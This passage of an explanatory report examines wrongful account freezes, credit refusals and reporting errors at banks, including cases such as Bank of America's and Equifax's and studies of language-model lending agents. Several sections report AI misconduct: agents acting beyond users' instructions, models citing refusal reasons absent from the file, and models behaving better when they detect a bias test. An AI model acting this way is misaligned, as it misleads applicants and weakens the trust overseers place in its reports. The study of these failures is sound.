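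Getting an account back was especially hard in California. The bank generally required cardholders there to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department. It hadn't warned the department about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

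Customers went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. On 18 March 2021 the bank switched from freezes to blocks that cardholders could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It continued to reject claims based on the filter alone until 8 June.

The CFPB counts about 188,000 claims that the bank wrongly rejected this way. More than 100,000 cardholders made claims that met at least one indicator. Calculating the filter's precision would also require a count of the dishonest claims it caught.

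The bureau imposed a $100 million penalty, ordered compensation, and barred the bank from freezing an unemployment-benefit card account based solely on an automated fraud filter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, imposed a separate $125 million penalty (OCC, 2022).

No AI agent was involved, and the filter was far simpler than most scoring models. An agent might have helped, because it could compare locations and contact cardholders at high volume. But a bank under the same pressure could give an agent the three indicators as its policy and ask it to clear the backlog. The agent would then reject the same honest claims and write a more convincing explanation for each rejection.

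### Thailand's freezes of accounts that received suspect money

In September 2025, Thai banks and police were targeting "mule accounts", which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. They suspended accounts because of where the money in them had come from, whereas Bank of America's filter assessed customers by their own claims.

After a victim reports a scam, investigators trace the money from the first mule account to each account that receives some of it. The police centre for technology crime and the banks had recently begun tracing the money further to try to recover more of it for victims, according to The Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). But the money also passes through honest businesses. If a mule pays at five shops and each shop pays five suppliers, the money reaches 30 more accounts in two steps, and all of them may belong to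 innocent people.

Shop owners and street vendors complained over the weekend of 13–14 September that they had lost access to their accounts without warning. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) describes long queues at cash machines and food sellers who put up signs refusing bank transfers. In January 2026, the central bank attributed unusually high cash withdrawals the previous September to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

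It is unclear how many of the suspended customers were innocent. The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, which officials said was not a significant increase. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* puts the weekly average for that month at the same number. At 500 reviews a day, checking one week's suspensions would take 20 days.

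Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. Such a link doesn't establish guilt, since a noodle seller who unknowingly serves a money mule has one too, so the review doesn't show that about 90% of the blocks were correct. The people who asked for help also weren't a random sample. More than 1,300 contacted the authorities' centre, but only 300 supplied the details it needed, and officials released about 10% of those.

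The authorities also disputed the word "freeze". In The Nation Thailand's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure*, an official says that banks hold only the sum that came from a suspicious account and that customers can use the rest. A full freeze requires a police seizure order. But the authorities said they would tell banks to suspend only the suspicious amount, which suggests that some banks had suspended more.

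The Nation Thailand reported that under the new rules, banks would release the money of people with no link to fraud within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Khaosod English reported a two-hour limit for appeals, with review sessions at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Banks were also to text instructions to affected customers the same night, and to suspend only accounts directly connected to a fraud case. The central bank was building a system to release innocent customers' money even if they hadn't complained. These changes would help innocent customers whether a person or an AI agent had placed the hold.

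Later Thai policy has still focused on mule accounts. The central bank's guidelines on digital fraud took effect on 17 December 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025). Thairath Online describes draft criteria that would suspend every account a mule-account owner holds at any bank, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim reports a crime. Acting earlier could save more money, but if a bank wrongly identified a customer as a mule, that customer would have no other account to use.

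The Thai and American freezes both happened before banks had agents that could block accounts on their own. They are good evidence that wrongful blocks can affect thousands of people and that slow unblocking makes them much worse, but they can't show how often an agent would make the wrong decision.

### A security agent tested on synthetic data

The prototype in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, June 2026) comes closer to a system that blocks accounts by itself. It combines three scores: one from a neural network that learns each account's usual behaviour, one from thresholds such as the number of payments in ten minutes, and one from patterns of transfers between accounts. The weighted total, from 0 to 1, determines the response.

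| Tier | Score | Main automated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.30 | Record the event |
| Medium | 0.30 to 0.60 | Request an extra identity check; place a hold that the customer can lift |
| High | 0.60 to 0.85 | Place a hard hold; block the session; alert an analyst |
| Critical | 0.85 and above | Freeze the account; page an analyst; ask compliance staff to consider a suspicious activity report |

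The design is ambiguous about who decides to freeze an account. According to the abstract, the agent acts independently at the low and medium tiers and escalates high-risk and critical actions to a person. But the paper lists hard holds and account freezes among the automated actions, and the advice to an analyst in a critical case is to confirm that the freeze is in place. This suggests that the analyst reviews the freeze after it happens. Freezing an account before review would put the system at level T4, even though a person joins the case immediately.

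Despite its name, the system is closer to a scoring model with fixed responses than to an AI agent. Its detection software responds in under a millisecond and doesn't plan an investigation. It would not look for the call in which the customer mentioned a new phone, but a chatbot would ask the customer whether they had made the payment.

Walusimbi and Ssentongo tested it on 90 days of invented activity in 3,470 accounts, with 237,669 transactions and 113,508 login sessions. They report results as F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of fraud that a detector catches:

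F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% recall and 8% precision, has an F1 of only 0.15.

| | Transactions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1, the new system | 0.787 | 0.867 |
| Overall F1, fixed rules | 0.562 | 0.733 |
| Average F1 across types of crime, the new system | 0.303 | 0.529 |
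| Average F1 across types of crime, fixed rules | 0.227 | 0.500 |

The overall scores are higher than the system's score for any single type of crime, so they probably measure whether it noticed any problem rather than whether it identified the right one. Its F1 score for mule activity, the subject of the Thai freezes, was 0.427. Noticing a problem matters most for a block, but identifying it correctly matters for the investigation that follows, because an analyst who receives the wrong theory may ask the customer for the wrong documents.

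The overall F1 score for transactions would probably fall sharply in a real bank, where fraud would be rarer than the 5.25% of transactions in the simulation. If precision and recall were both 0.787, which would produce the reported score, the system wrongly flagged about 1.2% of legitimate transactions. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 0.06 if only one transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent.

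The invented data may also be too simple. Fixed rules achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on three types of session attack, and real criminals are unlikely to be so easy to catch with fixed rules. The new system scored between 0.427 and 0.740 on the same attacks. Walusimbi and Ssentongo write that the system needs retraining on real data before any bank uses it. They also declare plans to sell the system through a company they founded.

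### What a bank can tell a blocked customer

A customer can correct a mistake more easily if the bank explains it, but the law sometimes prevents that. The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to tip someone off about a report if that is likely to harm an investigation. A bank that says "we froze your account because of these three deposits" might reveal that a report exists. Banks also have a practical reason not to explain, since a fraudster who learns what triggered the alert can avoid triggering it next time.

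False positives are harder to fix when the bank doesn't tell customers what it suspects, because innocent customers can't rebut the suspicion and may not know what evidence to send. The customer with the leaking roof, for example, might send a passport when the investigator needs the roofer's invoice.

However, a bank can usually confirm that it has blocked the account, list the services that still work, ask for particular documents and say when it expects to decide, all without mentioning a report. Until December 2020, Bank of America sent Californian cardholders letters that rejected their claims without mentioning that it had also frozen their accounts. It then began sending a separate letter several days after each freeze, but the CFPB found that some customers never received any notice.

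US law gives a bank ten business days to investigate a timely report of an unauthorised transfer and give the customer a result. The bank can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed money, and 90 days in some cases. These deadlines apply to the customer's claim, so they don't by themselves limit how long a bank can keep an account frozen on its own suspicion.

An agent that talks to blocked customers may reveal too much or invent a harmless explanation. Bank of America's call-centre contractors falsely told some cardholders that the state had ordered the freeze. A language model could mislead every caller in the same way. As a precaution, a bank can give this agent a short list of facts it may disclose and no access to the regulatory reports.

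### Weighing wrongful blocks against delay

If a person had to review every case before the bank blocked an account, the stolen money would sometimes be gone by then. Victims are also slow to notice and report scams. An assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand told Khaosod English that they take about 20 hours on average, by which time criminals have moved the money and spent some of it.

Delay can also lead to more wrongful blocks. As stolen money keeps moving, it passes through more innocent people's accounts, and investigators following the trail may suspend more of those accounts. A quick and accurate hold on the first transfer would protect both the victim and innocent account holders such as the noodle seller.

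In the worked example, the detector blocks 11.1 innocent accounts for every guilty one. If each correct block prevents a loss of £2,000, a rough comparison suggests that the policy does more good than harm only if a wrongful block costs an innocent customer less than about £180 on average. A two-hour hold on one payment probably costs less than that, but a three-week freeze that leads to missed rent probably costs more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent accounts, the break-even cost would rise to about £1,800.

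These figures support letting software place short, narrow holds but requiring much stronger evidence for long freezes and closures. Without improving its detector, a bank can also reduce the harm by holding one payment instead of the whole account, or by answering appeals within hours, as Thailand promised.

Banks may not strike this balance unprompted, because they and their customers bear different losses. Bank of America promised cardholders they would not be liable for unauthorised use of their cards if they reported it in reasonable time. Each claim it accepted therefore cost the bank money, while the cardholder bore the immediate loss from a wrongful rejection. An agent that learns only from the bank's losses would be similarly biased towards rejecting claims.

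### Customers' own agents

Some customers now use their own AI agents to manage their money. In October 2026 several large US banks restricted these agents, so a bank could block a legitimate customer because of how they log in.

JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would keep outside agents out of client accounts until it had built tools to protect customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they make. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Schwab also restrict these agents.

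Customers generally give these agents access to their accounts themselves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes people giving a username and password to an agent that the bank hasn't vetted, which breaks the bank's terms of service. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act beyond their users' instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Beliūnas notes that the most alarming claims remain unverified.

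The reports by Mills and Albu describe banks shutting out agents, not customers losing access to their accounts. In principle, customers can still log in themselves. But the restrictions stop legitimate customers from using a tool they have chosen, which would be more than an inconvenience for anyone who relies on an agent because they find banking websites difficult. Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, so an agent may still be able to check a balance even if it can't pay a bill.

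A bank could also mistake a person for an agent. Executives told Mills that they struggle to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer has authorised one. Suppose that agents make 2% of a million logins, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human logins. It would flag 18,000 agent logins and 9,800 human ones. Precision would be 65%, far higher than in the fraud example because agents would be much more common than fraudsters, but nearly as many legitimate users would be affected as in that example. Asking them for an extra identity check would do little harm, but freezing their accounts would create another review queue.

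A customer's AI agent could set off an ordinary fraud alert. If it logs in from an unfamiliar machine at night and adds a payee, it looks much like a thief with a stolen password. If the bank's fraud agent investigates, it needs to find out whether the customer authorised the login, which the login record alone may not show.

Besides security, the banks have a financial reason for caution. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, against an average of 0.1% on US checking accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but a customer has reason to ask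 whether a particular block prevents theft or keeps cheap deposits in the bank.

Wells Fargo has changed its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, as described in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). A customer whose agent pays the wrong person may therefore have to bear the loss. According to Mills, banks are also preparing for more serious incidents, including by planning ways to restore customers' access quickly.

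## Wrongly declined credit applications

A wrongly declined credit application is harder to notice than a blocked card. The applicant usually can't tell whether the lender made a mistake, and the lender can't easily tell either, because it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The large documented cases of wrongful refusal involve ordinary lending software, while the evidence on language models comes from experiments.

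### From application to notice

Suppose an electrician in Ohio applies for a $15,000 loan to buy a van. She left her employer nine months ago to work for herself, moved in the summer and paid off an overdue credit card in March. She can afford the loan. A lender's AI agent processes her application in seven steps, and an error at any of them could lead to a refusal.

The identity check compares the applicant's name, address and date of birth with outside records. If the addresses don't match, a fixed rule can only report the mismatch. An agent can look at her driving licence and an electricity bill, work out that she has moved, and continue the application. It can also mistake the mismatch for fraud and stop the application, although a change of address has no bearing on whether she will repay.

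Next, the agent fetches her credit file from a credit reporting agency, a company that collects records of people's debts. The file is out of date and lists the card as overdue. The agent also has her bank statements, which include the final payment. An agent could notice the conflict and ask about it, but in simulated banks, agents often read the relevant record and then failed to use it.

A self-employed applicant has no payslips, so the agent verifies her income from tax returns and bank statements. If a page of the tax return is missing, her income is unknown, but an agent that has to fill in an income field may enter zero, or only the part shown in the documents it has. The lender's systems then process her application as if she had little or no income.

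A scoring model then calculates a credit score from the file and the income. The agent supplies some of these inputs, and the model can't check whether they are correct. If the agent enters her monthly income of $4,800 as her annual income, the score will be far too low.

The lender's policy might also require two years of stable employment. The electrician has nine months in her own business after six years in the same trade. A human underwriter assessing her application might ask a manager what the rule means. An agent may choose the stricter reading, and will probably choose it again for other newly self-employed applicants.

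An agent deciding on a credit application can usually approve it, refuse it, refer it to a person or ask for more information. US rules let a lender answer an incomplete application with a notice that lists what is missing and sets a deadline, so a missing page does not have to lead to a refusal. But asking for the page keeps the case open, so an agent with a target for closing cases has an incentive to refuse instead.

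The last step is the adverse action notice. If it gives insufficient income as the reason when the problem was a missing page, the electrician may wait a year to reapply instead of sending the page that afternoon.

Small error rates add up over seven steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 7% of applications will contain at least one error. At 95% accuracy per step, about 30% will. Many of these errors won't change the decision, and a person may catch others. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, "income could not be verified", has little reason to open the tax return.

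### Wrong credit scores from Equifax

In 2022, Equifax, one of the largest US credit reporting agencies, sent lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. The cause was an ordinary coding error, which the CFPB described in a January 2025 consent order. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on the date, such as a person's history of late credit card payments. After the change, the server calculated these using a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was in the past, for example, an old missed payment would have looked more recent than it was. The scoring formulas still worked, but they were using wrong facts. The error lasted until 8 April.

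Equifax found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms, but it didn't count refusals. A 10-point drop matters most to people near a lender's cut-off. If the cut-off is 660, an applicant with a true score of 665 would fail at 655, while one with a true score of 740 would still pass at 730.

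The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring server. The $15 million penalty also covered failures in Equifax's handling of disputes, which help explain how an outdated record can stay on file. Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, it accepted without review the answer from the company that had supplied the record. It rejected credible documents because they lacked details such as a full account number, and its staff didn't look at most documents submitted online. Errors could also return after Equifax had deleted them, for example when a lender sold a debt and the new owner reported it again.

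An agent working for a lender would have had little chance of spotting the wrong scores, because each was a plausible number from a trusted source. It might have questioned a sudden drop if it had seen an earlier score for the same person. A lender could more easily have noticed a shift in the average score across all its applicants.

### Wells Fargo's loan modifications

Wells Fargo made a similar error with loan modifications, which change a mortgage's terms to help borrowers who have fallen behind keep their homes. From at least 2011 until April 2018, the bank's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees included in its calculation. As a result, the bank failed to offer modifications to some borrowers who qualified, the CFPB found in a 2022 consent order. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

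The bank noticed the problem in late 2013 but concluded that it didn't affect borrowers' chances of a modification. It tried to correct the fee calculation anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications.

Estimates of the harm then grew. In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had wrongly failed to help about 625 customers and had foreclosed on 400 of them (Fortune, *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes*, 2018). By November the figures had risen to 870 refusals and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). The CFPB's order refers to about 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes and $77.2 million in compensation, an average of about $24,000 per account. The order may cover a wider range of outcomes than the bank's earlier counts.

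Wells Fargo said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). Some of these households might have lost their homes even with a loan modification, but nobody can check because they never received one.

In a separate error between 2013 and 2018, the bank recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead and never assessed whether they qualified for a modification. An agent that checked for recent calls or payments might have caught the error.

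After such an error in ordinary software, engineers can correct the formula, rerun the old cases and count how many results change. That is harder with an agent, which may give a different answer on the same case even if nothing has been corrected.

### Earnest's automatic refusals and inaccurate reasons

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegations in the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, concern scoring models, fixed rules and human underwriters, not AI agents. Earnest denies the allegations, and because it settled, no court has tested them.

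Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. It applied this "knockout rule" before applicants could submit a full application, so nobody assessed whether they could repay. The state alleged that the rule risked discriminating by national origin. Until September 2017, one of its scoring models also used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. According to the state, this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

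The notices could also give the wrong reason for a refusal. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out factors that could lower a score, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the real reason wasn't there, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but this model sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

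The settlement requires Earnest to have a way to validate each reason on every notice. A lender would need the same check if a language model wrote the notices.

### Whether language models give the same answer twice

Han tested consistency with 32 real applications for home-equity credit. A conventional scoring model had approved 10, referred 10 to a person and refused 12. Han ran each application five times through a small language model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In some tests a single agent decided, while in others a chain of agents wrote reports for one another and the last one decided.

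| Set-up | Runs that matched the most common answer for the file | Approved | Referred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten agents | 62% | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| Fifty agents | 74% | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| One agent, randomness switched off | 100% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten agents, randomness switched off | 98% | 2 | 15 | 15 |

The last three columns count each file once, by its most common answer. With randomness switched off, the single agent was completely consistent because it approved everyone, including all 12 applicants the scoring model had refused. The chain of fifty refused nearly everyone. A lender that measured only consistency would rate the single agent as flawless and might not notice that the chain had stopped distinguishing between applicants.

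The small model is a poor guide to how well current models would assess credit. In a separate test with 32 invented financial cases, Claude Opus 5 gave its most common answer for the case in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a credit application that should clearly have been approved, because of a single late payment. One exception is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that even a strong model can occasionally treat identical applicants differently.

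Model updates caused more changes. Han ran the 32 invented cases on four versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days. The first two agreed on every case, but each of the later two gave a different answer in three. Every changed answer was more cautious. The cases covered trading and money laundering as well as credit, but in lending, more caution means fewer approvals. An applicant could therefore get a different answer in June than in January, even if neither the application nor the bank's policy had changed.

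### Differences between groups of applicants

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's neighbourhood affects a language model's decision. They gave four small models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. One version described the real neighbourhood, where a large share of residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other used figures from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were the same in both.

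Agarwal and colleagues compared refusal rates for three groups in each of five states, which gave 15 comparisons per model. Each gap in the table is the average over those comparisons, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant gap | Average gap, basic prompt | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
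|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications but only 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably narrow the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood halved Llama's average gap but slightly increased Qwen's. A general reminder to be unbiased and obey equal-credit law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 percentage points.

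These gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The prompt stated the minority share of the population and left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The prompt also used a format the models weren't trained for, which may have weakened the instructions. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models, which the study didn't test. But an agent that can search for information might find out about a neighbourhood even if the lender leaves it out of the file.

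The study can't establish whether the models were accurate. Real lenders had refused all of these applicants, yet Llama approved about 45% of the original applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama may have approved too many, or the lenders may have refused too many, but there are no repayment records to check because these lenders never made the loans.

Other experiments produced mixed results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in mortgage approval rates between applicants with typically Black and typically White names. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while human participants had weaker and less consistent biases. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bowen and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo made racially unequal decisions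 when the application stated the applicant's race.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers run the tests. If a prompt shows the same applicant under four names, a model may recognise a bias test and behave better than usual. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared such obvious tests with disguised ones by sending 40,726 requests, some of them based on loan files, to five recent models. According to its subtitle, the effects of test design rival those of demographic bias. A lender that runs only the obvious test could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent is fair.

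### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision on a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A reference to the lender's internal standards isn't specific enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen gave between 4.5 and 6 reasons on average.

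In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The circular had said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for a refusal. The bureau also withdrew a circular on how to use its sample forms, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). But withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it interprets, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

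The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a larger change that took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The other two changes concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, so the duty to give reasons remains.

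Federal equal-credit law is therefore a weaker basis for challenging an agent over unequal refusal rates alone. A lender that uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race still takes a legal risk. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advises lenders to focus on deliberate differences in treatment and on such proxies, without abandoning disparate-impact analysis. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules of their own, and it predicts lawsuits over the federal change.

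### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human involvement, give their view and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

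The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends refusals, if staff almost always accept its recommendations. An employee's sign-off alone would then not be enough for the bank to argue that a human had made the decision.

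*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation that a person can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

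A lender could tell the electrician, for instance, that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been less than 40% of her income. To say so honestly, the lender would need to know that this change would have altered the agent's decision.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent can write a plausible reason for declining credit even if that reason didn't affect the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

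In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, some of the reasons given for refusals had no basis in the applications. Llama-Open-Finance refused some applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia both in their original form and with a White neighbourhood substituted. In these cases, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the altered versions, although the prompts contained no credit history. An applicant given this reason might spend months repairing a credit record that the model never received.

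Mistral refused both versions at almost the same rate but explained the refusals differently. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Across the four models, "other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 comparisons. A reminder to be fair increased this to 35.

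Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the real lenders' reasons using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons both gave divided by the number of different reasons either gave. If a lender cites debt and collateral while a model cites debt, credit history and "other", they share one reason out of four, which gives 0.25. The models' averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Low agreement doesn't prove that a model misreported its reasons, because it may have refused the applicant on different grounds from the lender.

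The wording of explanations can also vary between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found consistent differences in their length, tone and hedging across five models. Two applicants given the same reason might therefore get different impressions of how firm the refusal is.

Han tests more directly whether a stated reason is true, though only on a conventional scoring model. The model refused one applicant with a risk estimate of 0.558, just above the cut-off of 0.55. Han then changed the facts behind three stated reasons, one at a time. Each change lowered the estimate below 0.55 and turned the refusal into a referral, as it should if the reasons were true.

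The test worked because Han had kept the version of the model that made the decision. A later version, trained on more data, gave the same applicant a score of 0.549 and a referral. An accurate explanation of that result couldn't have explained the earlier refusal. The update changed the outcome for 23 of 1,937 applicants, although the two versions were almost equally accurate overall.

Han didn't test whether agents' explanations are faithful, but a lender could adapt the method. Suppose an agent refuses the electrician because her debts are too high:

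1. The lender saves the file, the instructions, the model version and everything that the agent's tools returned.
2. It reruns the unchanged case ten times to see how much the answer varies. Say the agent refuses nine times.
3. It lowers the debts in the file, leaves everything else alone and reruns the case ten times. If the agent still refuses nine times, the debts alone probably didn't determine the result.
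4. It restores the debts and changes a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the neighbourhood. If refusals fall to two in ten, the stated reason probably left out an important cause.

The third step can mislead if an applicant has two serious problems, because removing one still leaves the other as enough reason to refuse. The lender would then need to change the two facts together as well as separately. Reruns are also unreliable if the lender rents the model and the supplier has updated it since the original decision. Han found that Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts the setting that reduces randomness, so the lender can't fully control a repeat run.

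A chain of agents can also give an incorrect explanation for declining credit. In Han's example, one agent retrieves the applicant's data, another assesses the risk and a third decides. If the risk agent leaves part of the applicant's income out of its summary, the third agent may report that income was too low. That explanation would match the summary but not the application. A lender can find the error only if it has kept the original documents and every message between the agents.

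It would be safer to let a scoring model or a written rule make the decision, and to calculate the reasons from that model or rule. The agent could still collect documents and put the reasons into plain language. This wouldn't prevent errors in the inputs, but the bank would know which rule or score led to the refusal.

### Why wrongful refusals go unnoticed

Missed payments eventually alert a bank to loans it should not have approved, but it has no repayment record for applicants it wrongly refused. Suppose a bank would normally approve 6,000 applications, of which 4%, or 240, would end in default. If an agent misreads income documents and refuses 300 of these applicants at random, about 288 of the people refused would have repaid. The remaining 5,700 loans would produce about 228 defaults, so the default rate would still be 4% and would not reveal the error.

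If the agent instead wrongly approves 300 extra applicants, 30% of whom default, the bank has 330 defaults on 6,300 loans. Its default rate rises to 5.2%, and managers start asking why. The wrongful refusals only lower the approval rate from 60% to 57%, which managers might attribute to weaker applicants.

The missing outcomes also affect later scoring models, because engineers train them on loans the bank made. If an agent refuses nearly everyone who has recently become self-employed, the next model will have few examples of how such people repay. Even the Earnest settlement, which requires the company to keep the inputs and predictions for every application, requires a repayment history only for loans that applicants received, since no other history exists.

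Lenders use reject inference to try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. They can assume that these applicants would have behaved like similar approved borrowers, but this fails if the two groups differ in ways that the file doesn't capture. They can also look at how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. That fails if nobody else lent to them, which is more likely when many lenders use the same model.

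A bank can obtain direct evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. Suppose it lends $5,000 to each of 200 such applicants, 10% of them default, and it loses 60% of each defaulted loan. The experiment would cost $60,000, before counting interest from the other borrowers. It would help the bank set a better cut-off, but it would probably miss the electrician, whose score is far below the cut-off because the agent recorded an income of zero.

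Rereading refused files is a better way to find errors of that kind. In the example, the bank now refuses 4,300 people, 300 of them (7%) because of misread documents. Someone who checks 100 random refusals against the original documents should find about seven such cases, but may find none if they check only the agent's summaries.

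## Regulatory reports that are wrong, missing or filed in bulk

When a bank reports a customer on suspicion of crime, the customer usually never finds out and so can't point out mistakes in the report, because the law forbids the bank to reveal it. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, gets a notice. Missing reports attract no complaints either, since customers lose nothing and the authorities don't know what they should have received. The largest known reporting failures happened in banks' ordinary systems, while the evidence on language models comes mainly from small tests of what they write.

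### What triggers each report

Banks send regulators threshold reports and suspicious activity reports about their customers, and periodic returns about their own finances. In the United States, reports about customers go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out what triggers them. The table adds the deadline for each report and who is responsible for it.

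| US report | Trigger | Deadline | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold report | Over $10,000 in cash in one day, by or for one person | 15 days after the transaction | The bank; software can prepare the report because it needs no judgement |
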